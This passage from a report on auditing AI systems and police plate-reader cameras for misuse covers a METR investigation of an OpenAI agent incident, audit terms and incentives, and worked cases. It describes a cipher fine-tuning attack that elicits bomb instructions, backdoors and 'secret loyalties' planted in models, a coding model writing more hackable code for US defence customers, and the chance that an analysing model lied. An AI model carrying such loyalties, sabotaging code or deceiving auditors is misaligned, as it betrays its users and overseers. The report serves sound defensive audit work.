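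The return visits greatly improved the evidence. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such searches tend to find what the searcher already expects. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This set covered agents that had used the main message board to coordinate.

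The investigators then checked how complete the new set was by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. An auditor of misuse could do the same with any second source of records, for example by taking 100 complaints from fraud victims and counting how many of the accounts involved appear in the case files the company handed over.

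There was too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. METR saw no specific sign that the model had lied in its analysis but could not rule it out. An auditor who uses an AI model to search for misuse should, where possible, pick one from a different developer.

### How the terms limit the conclusion

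OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mainly about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why. One came from OpenAI. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. A customer could therefore learn from the report what the agents did in July, but not whether OpenAI has prevented a repeat.

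Similar terms would weaken a misuse audit in similar ways. The last column of the table gives hypothetical examples from an audit of a chatbot company with a fraud problem.

| Term | Effect at OpenAI | Effect in a fraud audit |
|---|---|---|
| Questions agreed in advance | The investigators did not judge the safeguards or the repairs | The auditor explains how one fraud ring worked but doesn't look for others |
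| No queries to the main model | They could read what it had done but not test what it would do in other conditions | The auditor can't test whether the model would still help the ring |
| The company supplies the records | They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves | The auditor may not know that some cases are missing |
| The company may redact non-public information | They could quote only 30 raw extracts from the agents' reasoning, against more than 100 in their private report | Readers can't check much of the evidence |

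Some of these terms had a reason. OpenAI told the investigators that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not query it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but the missing test still leaves the same gap in the evidence.

Redaction can do more damage than it appears to, because it can make clean reports less trustworthy. Suppose auditors examine 100 companies, 50 of which have a serious problem, and find the problem in 40 of those 50. If every auditor can publish freely, 60 companies get a clean report and 10 of them (17%) have a problem. Now suppose companies can remove three-quarters of the bad findings without leaving a trace. Another 30 companies with a problem then appear clean, so 40 of the 90 clean reports (44%) are wrong. The chance of a problem was 50% before any audit, so a clean report is now only weak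 evidence that a company has no problem.

OpenAI's agreement avoided the worst of this by letting the investigators describe the terms and comment on the redactions. They stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it, and readers can rely on that statement if they trust the investigators.

The company's influence is harder to see when the auditor softens the text without being asked. METR acknowledges in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with companies. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for admitting the pressure, but readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been blunter.

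Losing official relationships with AI companies would hurt some evaluators more than others. In the comments under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a representative of Redwood writes that it would be "a bummer" for Redwood but would not threaten its existence.

For better terms, Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators see whatever employees doing similar work can see, and that a company explain any refusal. The company could redact sensitive information, but the evaluator would control the text and have to say whether each redaction matters. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to count an unjustified refusal against the company, as financial auditors already may. The company would then have less to gain by withholding a damaging log.

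### How often companies act on outside findings

Even an auditor with good access and complete freedom to publish may find that nothing changes. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Casper, Singh and two colleagues looked for public evidence that companies had acted on outside evaluations. They collected 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026, containing 1,120 distinct findings. Of these findings, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described a possible safety hazard by the standards in companies' own frameworks.

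The researchers classed 179 findings as significant risks and found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 of them (86%). A response counted only if the company documented a change, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and attributed it to the finding.

Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of serious warnings that have no documented response, since a company may fix a jailbreak quietly to avoid advertising the weakness or admitting that a critic was right. The remaining 14% is therefore a minimum for how often companies respond. Still, an undocumented repair is of little use to a customer or regulator, who can't tell it from no repair.

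The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, and that only one case involved binding action. Outside evaluation of AI is thus unlike a food inspection, which can close a kitchen. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports a similar concern from Bogen, who once worked on responsible AI at Meta and argues that outside testing alone won't make leading models safe.

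Charnock and colleagues suggest making one senior employee accountable for responding to an embedded assessment. The company would publish a list of the recommendations it intends to adopt and report its progress, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board. These steps would not compel the company to act, but they would leave a record if it decided not to.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

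The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI rest entirely on evaluations by companies themselves or by vendors they select. This overlooks uninvited tests, such as FAR.AI's attacks on four leading models, but it is close to true for audits that need inside access. An auditor who hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient with the client, even if the fee is the same whatever they find.

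METR tries to avoid this by refusing payment for such assessments, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models during the investigation. Those credits funded the analysis and did not enrich METR, but the investigators could hardly have done the work without them, and OpenAI could have declined to provide them.

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. They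 also sent independent engineers to repeat some measurements. In the second year, they paid auditors partly according to how accurate their reports were.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, while the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from hiring more honest people.

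The plants' average emissions also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. Those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator could impose heavy penalties, including closure.

### How far the Gujarat result applies to AI

An AI company that picks its own auditor can hire a different one next time, just as a factory owner in Gujarat could. Taking that choice away should make AI auditors more candid, as it did in Gujarat. The Federation of American Scientists wants a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. Brundage and colleagues require that the money for a level 3 audit come from someone other than the auditee. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of companies listed in America.

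Re-checking a misuse audit would be harder than re-checking a pollution audit. An engineer in Gujarat could return to the same chimney and take another reading. If a second team of testers finds a jailbreak that the first team missed, the first team may have been lazy or dishonest, the second may have been lucky, or the company may have changed the model in between.

Re-checks work by deterring auditors from filing false reports, so they depend on how reliably the re-checker recognises one. Suppose a re-checker repeats one audit in five and always recognises a false report. An auditor who expects to gain $100,000 in future business by lying will be deterred only if getting caught costs more than $500,000. If the re-checker recognises only half of the false reports it re-checks, the penalty has to exceed $1 million. Some parts of a misuse audit would be easy to re-check, though, because a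 second reviewer can read the same 100 case files or rerun saved attacks on a stored copy of the model.

Random assignment also needs enough interchangeable auditors. Only a few organisations can competently test safeguards against biological weapons, and many of the best experts own shares in AI companies. Professional rules in other fields commonly treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees. With so few leading AI companies to audit, specialist firms may struggle to stay below that threshold. Even without random assignment, a neutral body could choose the auditor from a short list, which would remove most of the company's influence.

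The largest difference between the Gujarat audits and outside audits of AI is the problem to be fixed. The auditors in Gujarat could enter the plant and measure the smoke, but many of them lied about the results. Outside auditors of AI have more often lacked the records they needed. Assigning auditors at random would not allow an auditor limited to seven agreed questions to ask more.

Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish violations that auditors reported. The experiment changed the auditors' incentives all at once, so it can't show which change mattered most, and the threat of punishment was present throughout. If AI companies kept control of access and faced no penalty for a bad result, paying auditors independently would probably make their reports more honest without changing the companies' behavior much.

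### What the law requires in December 2026

Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want compulsory audits, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. The main commitments so far differ in how binding they are and in what auditors are meant to examine.

| Rule | Main commitment | Timing |
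|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of leading models with more than $500 million in annual revenue hire an independent third party each year to audit compliance, and publish a summary | From 1 January 2028 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models | Already applies to signatories |
| White House accord | Six companies each hire an external auditor | By 31 December 2026 |

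According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July. It is the strongest of the three laws because it requires an annual audit. But the auditor checks compliance with the law's requirements, which include publishing a framework for managing risk, and could confirm that a company has met them without judging whether its framework is any good. The law addresses catastrophic risks, so the audit may not cover ordinary fraud or stalking.

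The EU code requires that evaluators have adequate access, information and time, a standard that some past evaluations would have failed. However, it covers evaluations of models, and an evaluator can test a model thoroughly without seeing any records of its use. The code also lets a signatory go without outside evaluators if its model is similar in safety to one that has already passed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. Carly Tryens, writing for AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, points out that rules like these require security and privacy during audits but give little guidance on how to achieve them.

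The White House accord dates from late September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It originally had no deadlines. The companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to a set of dates in early December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

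By the end of the year, each company is also to form an internal team to monitor model safety and publish a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards should follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance. But the audits have no completion date. A company could meet its December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who might not report for a year or more.

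### When companies decide whether a law covers them

New York City has tried compulsory audits of algorithms, with disappointing results. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias each year and publish a summary. The law applies only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and the employer decides whether it does.

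For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for audit results and found 18 audit reports. The other 373 employers might have been breaking the law, using no automated hiring tool, or using one they had decided the law didn't cover. Outsiders couldn't tell which, so a job applicant who found no audit had no good grounds for a complaint.

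The city did little to check whether companies were complying. When New York State's comptroller reviewed enforcement in December 2025, the city agency had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

SB 315 should avoid part of this problem, since a company's revenue is easier to establish than how much a manager relied on a score. But its revenue threshold leaves out smaller companies, including any that might offer a powerful open-weight model with the safeguards removed. Even when a law applies, someone has to decide which products and records the audit will cover. If the company decides, it can leave out a weak product, much as New York employers left out their hiring tools.

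### The dispute over embedded assessments

After the first two assessments, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to letting in more embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues welcome this and want the evaluators to work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. They argue mainly that outsiders can't properly assess some safeguards from a distance. A company can send an auditor a model's answers, but it can't easily send a live monitoring system and the people who respond to its alerts. Evaluators on site can also follow up anything unexpected in person with whoever is responsible.

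Their proposal deals mostly with how companies use AI internally. An evaluator studying misuse by customers could use the same access to see whether staff read the flags, how long a ban takes and which accounts come back.

In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight at all. The question is reasonable because Anthropic's chief executive described the company as "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. The company could withdraw that commitment without anyone else's agreement, even at the moment when the evaluators find something serious.

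The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that poorly designed schemes could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. For example, a company might respond to a lawsuit by citing a favourable audit that never examined the harm in question. A companion article, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), accepts that outsiders could bring fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise than internal reviewers, but adds that researchers still find it very hard to design evaluations that measure what they are meant to measure. Better access would not solve that problem, a point that Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes in its title.

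Both sides could be right about the two assessments so far. The defenders' case is strongest for faults that a company would like to know about, and the evaluator at Anthropic did find weaknesses that the company had missed, which is hard to dismiss as public relations. But each company chose to be assessed and limited what the evaluators could examine, so the critics' case is strongest for faults that a company would prefer to hide.

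In *Send Them In*, Leicht proposes that the US government secure evaluators' access, which would prevent a company from ending an awkward assessment by asking them to leave. Leicht prefers this to giving national security agencies the main role, which would move power away from democratic oversight. The trade-off between access and independence that Goyal and colleagues describe would remain, because evaluators with guaranteed access could still gradually adopt the company's point of view.

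Some participants in this debate have money at stake. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the White House accord for a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the AI auditors. The article discloses that Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance services. Desai would probably gain from a rule requiring accreditation. Several of Brundage's co-authors also work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI systems, including Apollo Research and UL Solutions. Their advice on how much auditing the world should buy deserves more caution than their technical account of what each level can detect, which is easy enough to check for internal consistency.

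## How to choose and combine audits: a procedure with worked cases

Few organisations can afford every kind of audit, and buying two that miss the same things wastes money. Choosing is easier when an organisation starts with the misuse it suspects rather than the audits on offer.

### Seven steps

1. **State the suspected misuse as a claim that evidence could refute.** No test result could contradict "our chatbot is used responsibly". "Every plate search last year concerned a documented case" is false if one search didn't. The claim should name the system, the period and the people it covers, so that nobody can redefine them after seeing the results.
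2. **Ask who would be doing it.** Nobody who might be a culprit, reports to one or gains from the misuse should be the only auditor. Such people can still help, since they often know the system best.
3. **Find where the misuse would leave a trace.** A jailbreak leaves a conversation in a log, and a planted loyalty may leave examples in the training data. A clean result means nothing if the auditor looked somewhere the misuse would not show.
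4. **Estimate how rare it is and calculate the workload.** To have a 95% chance of meeting misuse that affects a share e of records, an auditor needs a random sample of about 3/e. If a tool screens N records, of which a share b are misuse, and it has detection rate d and false positive rate f, people will have to review N × [bd + (1 − b)f] flags. When b is a guess, the auditor should try a high and a low value.
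5. **Fix the minimum access and what could replace it.** An auditor who has not done this before negotiating tends to accept whatever the auditee offers. If the auditee refuses both the access and the substitute, the auditor should narrow the claim or decline the work.
6. **Write down what a clean result will allow anyone to say.** The auditor drafts the sentence in advance, with blanks for the numbers. If it would reassure nobody, there is still time to change the audit.
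7. **Settle timing, publication and escalation.** Somebody has to receive bad news and have a deadline for acting on it. In her talk, Bogen described organisations that call a finding interesting and carry on regardless, which is harder to do if they have agreed on the consequences beforehand.

### What each type of audit can reveal

The table uses one word for each of the four audit questions: *ability* (could the system help a wrongdoer?), *safeguards* (do they work?), *occurrence* (is misuse happening?) and *response* (does the organisation detect misuse and act on it?).

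| Audit | Questions it answers | User misuse | Operator misuse | Developer misuse | What it cannot reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test or uplift trial | Ability | Yes | No | No | Whether anyone has tried | Up to $1.9 million for a laboratory trial |
| Red-teaming | Safeguards | Yes | No | Only by luck | Attacks that nobody tried | Specialists' time, for every release |
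| Screening of training data | Ability, occurrence | Yes, if customers retrain the model | No | Yes, if the data are genuine | Faults planted by other means | Access to confidential data |
| Inspection of model internals | Ability | Partly | No | Partly | Faults unlike those the tools were tested on | Secure access and rare skills |
| Log audit | Occurrence, response | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Use that leaves no record | Reviewers' time, users' privacy |
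| Observation from outside | Occurrence, some safeguards | Public misuse only | Only if someone releases the logs | Partly, by comparing answers | Private use, intent | Legal risk, closed accounts |
| Internal review of controls | Response | Yes | Partly | Rarely | Misuse directed from the top | Staff time, and outsiders may not believe it |
| Third-party review with inside access | Response, and whatever else the terms allow | Yes | Yes | Partly | Anything the terms exclude | From about $300,000 |

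Two audits make a good pair when they fail for different reasons. If each misses 40% of cases and the misses are unrelated, together they miss 16%. If they miss the same cases, together they still miss 40%.

### Case 1: customers who retrain a model

A company processes 10,000 fine-tuning jobs a month, of which 10 are malicious. It claims its checks stop at least half of the malicious jobs before the customer can use the model. The suspects are customers, so the company's own staff can do the audit. However, employees whose pay depends on fine-tuning sales should not set the alarm threshold.

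The misuse leaves traces in the training data and in the finished model's behavior, though the behavior sometimes appears only when the auditor prompts the model in the right way. Egler and colleagues describe an attack that teaches a model to converse in a cipher. Their auditing agent read three training examples, worked out the cipher and sent an encoded request for bomb-making instructions. The original model could not interpret the request, while the retrained one gave instructions.

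With all its tools, the agent would flag about 6 malicious jobs a month (56.2% of them) and 100 harmless ones (1%), so about 1 flag in 19 would be right. Reviewing the flags at an hour each would take about two-thirds of one employee's time. If there were only one malicious job a month, the workload would hardly change, but only about 1 flag in 180 would be right.

Loosening the threshold is not worthwhile. At a 5% false positive rate the agent caught 60.1%, so the company would face 400 more false alarms a month and catch one more malicious job every two or three months. A smaller set of tools may suit the company better. With only the training data, questions and harmful requests adapted to the data, the agent caught 45.3% with no false alarms in 100 audits.

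The true rate could still be as high as 3%, or 300 false alarms a month, but the company can measure it. Almost all its jobs are harmless, so the share the agent flags in the first month will be very close to the false positive rate.

The agent needs access to at least the training data. If customers object to employees reading it, the agent can read it and show people only the jobs it flags. Questioning the finished model can't replace reading the data, because with questions alone the agent caught 1.4% of malicious jobs, which in this case means one every seven months. Of all the audits, this one would mislead the company most.

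Before any check, a job has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being malicious. If the agent uses all its tools and does not flag the job, the chance falls to about 1 in 2,300. The company can therefore say that it checked the job with a method that catches about half of known attacks, but it can't call the job safe.

Monitoring how customers use their finished models would catch many of the malicious jobs that the audit misses, since a customer has to use the model to do harm with it. If the audit misses about four of these jobs a month and the monitor catches half of them, about two would remain. A cipher could defeat both checks, so the monitor should also flag conversations it can't read.

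If its budget is small, the company can skip asking the model general questions, running the standard set of harmful requests, and randomly checking unflagged jobs. A random check of 300 unflagged jobs would have only about a 12% chance of including a malicious one. The company would learn more by secretly submitting 100 malicious jobs of its own, which would measure the detection rate to within about 10 percentage points.

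The check has to finish before the customer receives the model. Most flagged customers are innocent, so they need a quick human review and a way to appeal. Confirmed cases should go to investigators who can look for linked accounts. The company can publish its detection and false alarm rates without describing the attacks it looks for.

### Case 2: a city checks its police

A city wants to know whether anyone misuses its Flock plate-reading cameras. It needs to test one claim about each group that might misuse them: that every search by its own officers last year concerned a documented case, and that no outside agency searched the cameras without permission.

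The police should not be the only auditors of the first claim. Neither the police nor Flock should be the only auditor of the second, since either may have set up the sharing wrongly. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) reports that a statewide search setting was on for 29 of Mountain View's 30 cameras without the city's knowledge, and that more than 250 Californian agencies made about 600,000 unauthorised searches.

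A Flock spokesperson told The Marshall Project (2026) that nobody can alter the audit log afterwards, so an officer can't hide a search. But someone still has to read the log. FOX6's *Milwaukee police audit shows Flock camera uses, possible misuse* (2026) reports that another spokesperson said in May 2026 there had been fewer than 15 cases of misuse among 140,000 users.

By September, *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Institute for Justice, 2026) listed 197 incidents. Some involve other brands of camera or honest errors, but dozens concern Flock users disciplined or charged since July. In Georgia, allegations multiplied after Flock released a tool for auditing searches (Croft, 2026, *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool*). The earlier count was probably low because few departments had looked for abuse.

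#### Searches by the city's own officers

An internal police audit in Atlanta gives a rough idea of how rare misuse might be. *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers* (Abusaid, 2026) reports that the audit flagged about 79 of 115,578 searches for further review, or 0.07%. Not all of those will turn out to be misuse, and it may have missed other cases. If the true rate were 0.07%, a random sample of 300 searches would have only a 19% chance of including any misuse. Raising that to 95% would take a sample of about 4,300 searches, or about 700 hours of review at ten minutes each.

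Personal misuse often involves many searches for the same few people, which makes it easier to find. The Institute for Justice lists a Texas officer who allegedly searched for his former girlfriend and people she knew more than 10,000 times. It also reports that a Florida deputy allegedly searched 300 times for a woman he wanted to date, and that reporters exposed him after noticing odd patterns in his department's audit data. A list of repeated searches would probably have exposed both officers, as it would have exposed the Sedgwick police chief.

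The list will also contain legitimate police searches. Milwaukee's audit for April 2026 showed 24 "outlier uses", including searches for a homicide suspect and for a car used to abduct a five-year-old. The auditor has to check each one against a case file. The list will miss small-scale misuse, such as the 10 searches that a Georgia deputy ran for a co-worker who had no access to the system.

Reading the officers' stated reasons for searches is the audit most likely to mislead the city here. In Norfolk, Virginia, the entries "cj", "stolen" and "inv" accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches, and nobody noticed that one officer kept typing "la la la la".

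#### Searches by outside agencies

In May 2026, the police chief of Redwood City, California, said the city had seen no evidence of unauthorised agencies using its system. The Almanac (2026), a local news outlet, reports that the police had been checking their own settings and not Flock's. A review of all 10,192,450 records then found 99 unauthorised queries. A random sample would have needed about 300,000 records to be likely to include even one of them, but a program can check the agency name in every record.

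That program needs its own list of permitted agencies. Most of the 99 queries happened because Flock had wrongly classed the agencies making them as Californian police, so a program using Flock's list would have let them through.

A permitted agency can also pass data to someone who isn't allowed to have it. San Francisco police found that a regional intelligence centre had made 299 improper queries for federal and out-of-state agencies, according to KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*. Nearby Menlo Park had said in May that it had reviewed all its 2025 searches and found no misuse, but it looked again after San Francisco's announcement. A second article in The Almanac (2026) reports that about 700 of the centre's 214,147 searches of Menlo Park's data broke the city's policy. Reviewers identified these searches from the reasons given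 for them, so the true number may be higher.

#### The audit the city should buy

The best two audits to combine are comparing officers' searches with case files and checking every outside search against an independent list. The auditor needs the complete log directly from Flock, the history of the sharing settings, and read access to case files. If the police withhold files on open cases, the auditor could at least check that a case number existed before the search.

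Austin, Texas, does much of this cheaply. Its police department runs its own quarterly audits, which the city auditor then checks. The auditor's *APD License Plate Reader* found that the department's figures were generally accurate, that some data were late or missing, and that the contract with Flock needed changes to rule out unauthorised sharing.

A city with little money can drop the sample of 4,300 and any test of how well the cameras read plates, since such a test doesn't show why officers search. It should keep the list of repeated searches, a random sample of 300 and the automatic check of outside agencies.

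If the audit finds no misuse, the city should report what it checked. Pasadena Now's *Audit Finds No Misuse of Pasadena Police Flock License Plate Reader System* (2026) describes an audit that "found no evidence of misuse", but that phrase could describe either a careful comparison with case files or a quick look at the reasons column. The city could instead write that all 300 sampled searches matched a case, so probably fewer than 1% of searches lack one.

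Atlanta now audits officers' use every month, and its police chief expected investigating the flagged searches to take up to 60 days. A city could set a 60-day deadline in advance, send the results to the council, and refer any case involving senior officers to a prosecutor outside the department.

### Case 3: a government fears that a model favours someone

A government department wants to use a language model to draft policy papers and write software, but worries that the model secretly serves someone else. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines this threat. A model might have a backdoor, or a *secret loyalty* that leads it to advance somebody's interests whenever it can.

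The department could test the claim that the quality of the model's work does not depend on who stands to gain from it. The developer is a suspect, so its own tests can't settle the matter. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* argues that the right auditor also depends on the suspected beneficiary. Agencies under the president have good reason to catch a model that favours its developer or a foreign state, but not one that favours the president's own officials. The paper proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office. That seems right for loyalty to the executive, but the department's own experts could test for loyalty to a supplier.

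#### Why the obvious test misleads

Questioning the model would mislead the department more than any other audit, though it may be the department's first idea. Lamerton and Roger trained models to encourage extreme acts that would help a particular politician. Even when the auditor knew the politician's name, the most successful of five ways of questioning exposed the loyalty in only 17% of 30 attempts on one model. Without the name, none of the five worked.

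Testing every plausible beneficiary in every plausible situation would take 40,000 conversations if there were 50 beneficiaries, 40 situations and 20 conversations for each pairing. The auditor would also need to repeat them with a model known to be clean, because a clean model can give answers that look loyal. When Lamerton and Roger gave an automated auditor all the details of the loyalty, their smallest tampered model showed loyal behaviour in 40% of conversations, but the untampered version gave loyal-looking answers in 70%.

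The training data are a better place to look. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model rate 100 random training conversations from a set in which about 1 in 32 was planted. It gave three its highest rating for concern, and one of those was planted. If only 1 in 10,000 were planted, the auditor would need to screen about 30,000 conversations to have a good chance of including a planted one. At the same error rate, the AI would give about 600 harmless conversations its highest rating. A skilled attacker might also write examples that look innocent.

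#### Changing only the customer

If the developer refuses access to the training data, the department can run a paired test, giving the model the same task many times and changing only who the work is for. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code* describes such a design for coding models, with 27 combinations of organisation and country. The prompt might say, for example, that the code is for a US defence contractor.

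Booz Allen (2026) reports running more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and one American model. The company is a government contractor, and its report describes a gap in the market for cheaper models, so its conclusions deserve some caution. A buyer can copy the design of the trials without relying on its conclusions.

Paired tests can find worrying differences. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US*, reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to write hackable code when told it was working for a US defence contractor.

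A buyer would need a large test to detect a difference of that size. Suppose 40% of programs written for an ordinary customer have a security flaw, compared with 47.6% of those written for the department, a relative increase of 19%. The buyer needs about 660 programs for each customer to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual standard of significance. But with 27 comparisons, that standard would produce one or two false alarms by chance. A standard strict enough to prevent this raises the number to about 1,300 programs for each customer.

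Even a real difference would not prove that someone planted it. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* mentions behaviour in an xAI model that the company called an unintended result of the model having information about who made it. This distinction may not matter much to a buyer, because flawed code is dangerous whether or not anyone intended the flaws.

#### What to ask for before signing

The department has most leverage before it signs a contract. A US government memorandum from December 2025 lets agencies ask suppliers for bias test results and details of changes made to comply with foreign regulations, according to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025). But Hickok's *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and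 for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The department should add to the contract a right to repeat its own tests after every update and to terminate if the model fails.

The best combination is a paired test by the department and a screening of the training data by an outside body that both sides trust. The department could publish the results but keep the test tasks secret, so that the developer can't train the model to pass them. Evidence that the model favours a senior official should go to the legislature's auditor, not to that official's staff.

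If money is short, the department can drop the open-ended questioning and the search through every possible beneficiary. It can instead run paired tests for the three or four parties with most to gain, using tasks from its own work. It should also scan all code for security flaws, whether a person or a model wrote it, because this offers some protection even if the audit misses a loyalty. If the result is clean, the department can report that it found no difference above a stated size for those parties and tasks, but it can't draw conclusions about parties it didn't test.

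### Where published guidance disagrees

Bogen advises auditors to start with a goal, such as informing the public or changing a company's behaviour, and then choose a scope and degree of independence to suit it. She also advises deciding before testing which results would cause concern, which agrees with the first and sixth steps. But she warns against pursuing specific questions at the expense of broader inquiry, and the seven steps are open to that criticism, because an auditor who starts with a suspicion will tend to find only what somebody already suspected. Setting aside perhaps a tenth of the budget for random samples and open-ended exploration would help.

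Other guidance gives less weight to who is suspected of misuse. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the AI companies' association, says that the right mix of third-party assessments depends on factors including how close a model is to a dangerous level of ability, where it is used and what expertise the developer has in-house. These factors are sensible for user misuse, but relying on them for developer misuse would let the developer, who is then the suspect, decide how much outside scrutiny it needs.

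Guidance from the accounting firm EY, summarised in Accounting Today's *The three ways to assess AI*, has a similar weakness. It covers the purpose of the assessment first, then its type, subject and timing, and lastly who should carry it out. If the subject is a set of records that the suspect controls, picking an independent assessor at the end will not fix the problem.

NTIA, a US government agency, expects that independent evaluators will often start from the organisation's own assessment (*Independent Evaluations*, 2024). That saves time in the fine-tuning case. In Redwood City, it would have directed an outside auditor to the police department's settings, but the fault was in Flock's settings.

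*Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* objects that much of the literature treats producing evidence and weighing it as one job. The two need different skills, so the department in the third case could hire programmers to run the paired tests and someone else to judge what the results mean for the contract.

The same essay discusses whether an assessor should give a company a bad score for refusing access or make a best guess. A bad score discourages secrecy, but the company can dismiss the assessor as ignorant. Under the fifth and sixth steps, the auditor would instead make a narrower claim and state what was missing. Redwood City's police chief eventually did this when she relayed Flock's view that the 99 queries had probably returned none of the city's images. She added that this was "not a guarantee" and that her department could not verify it.
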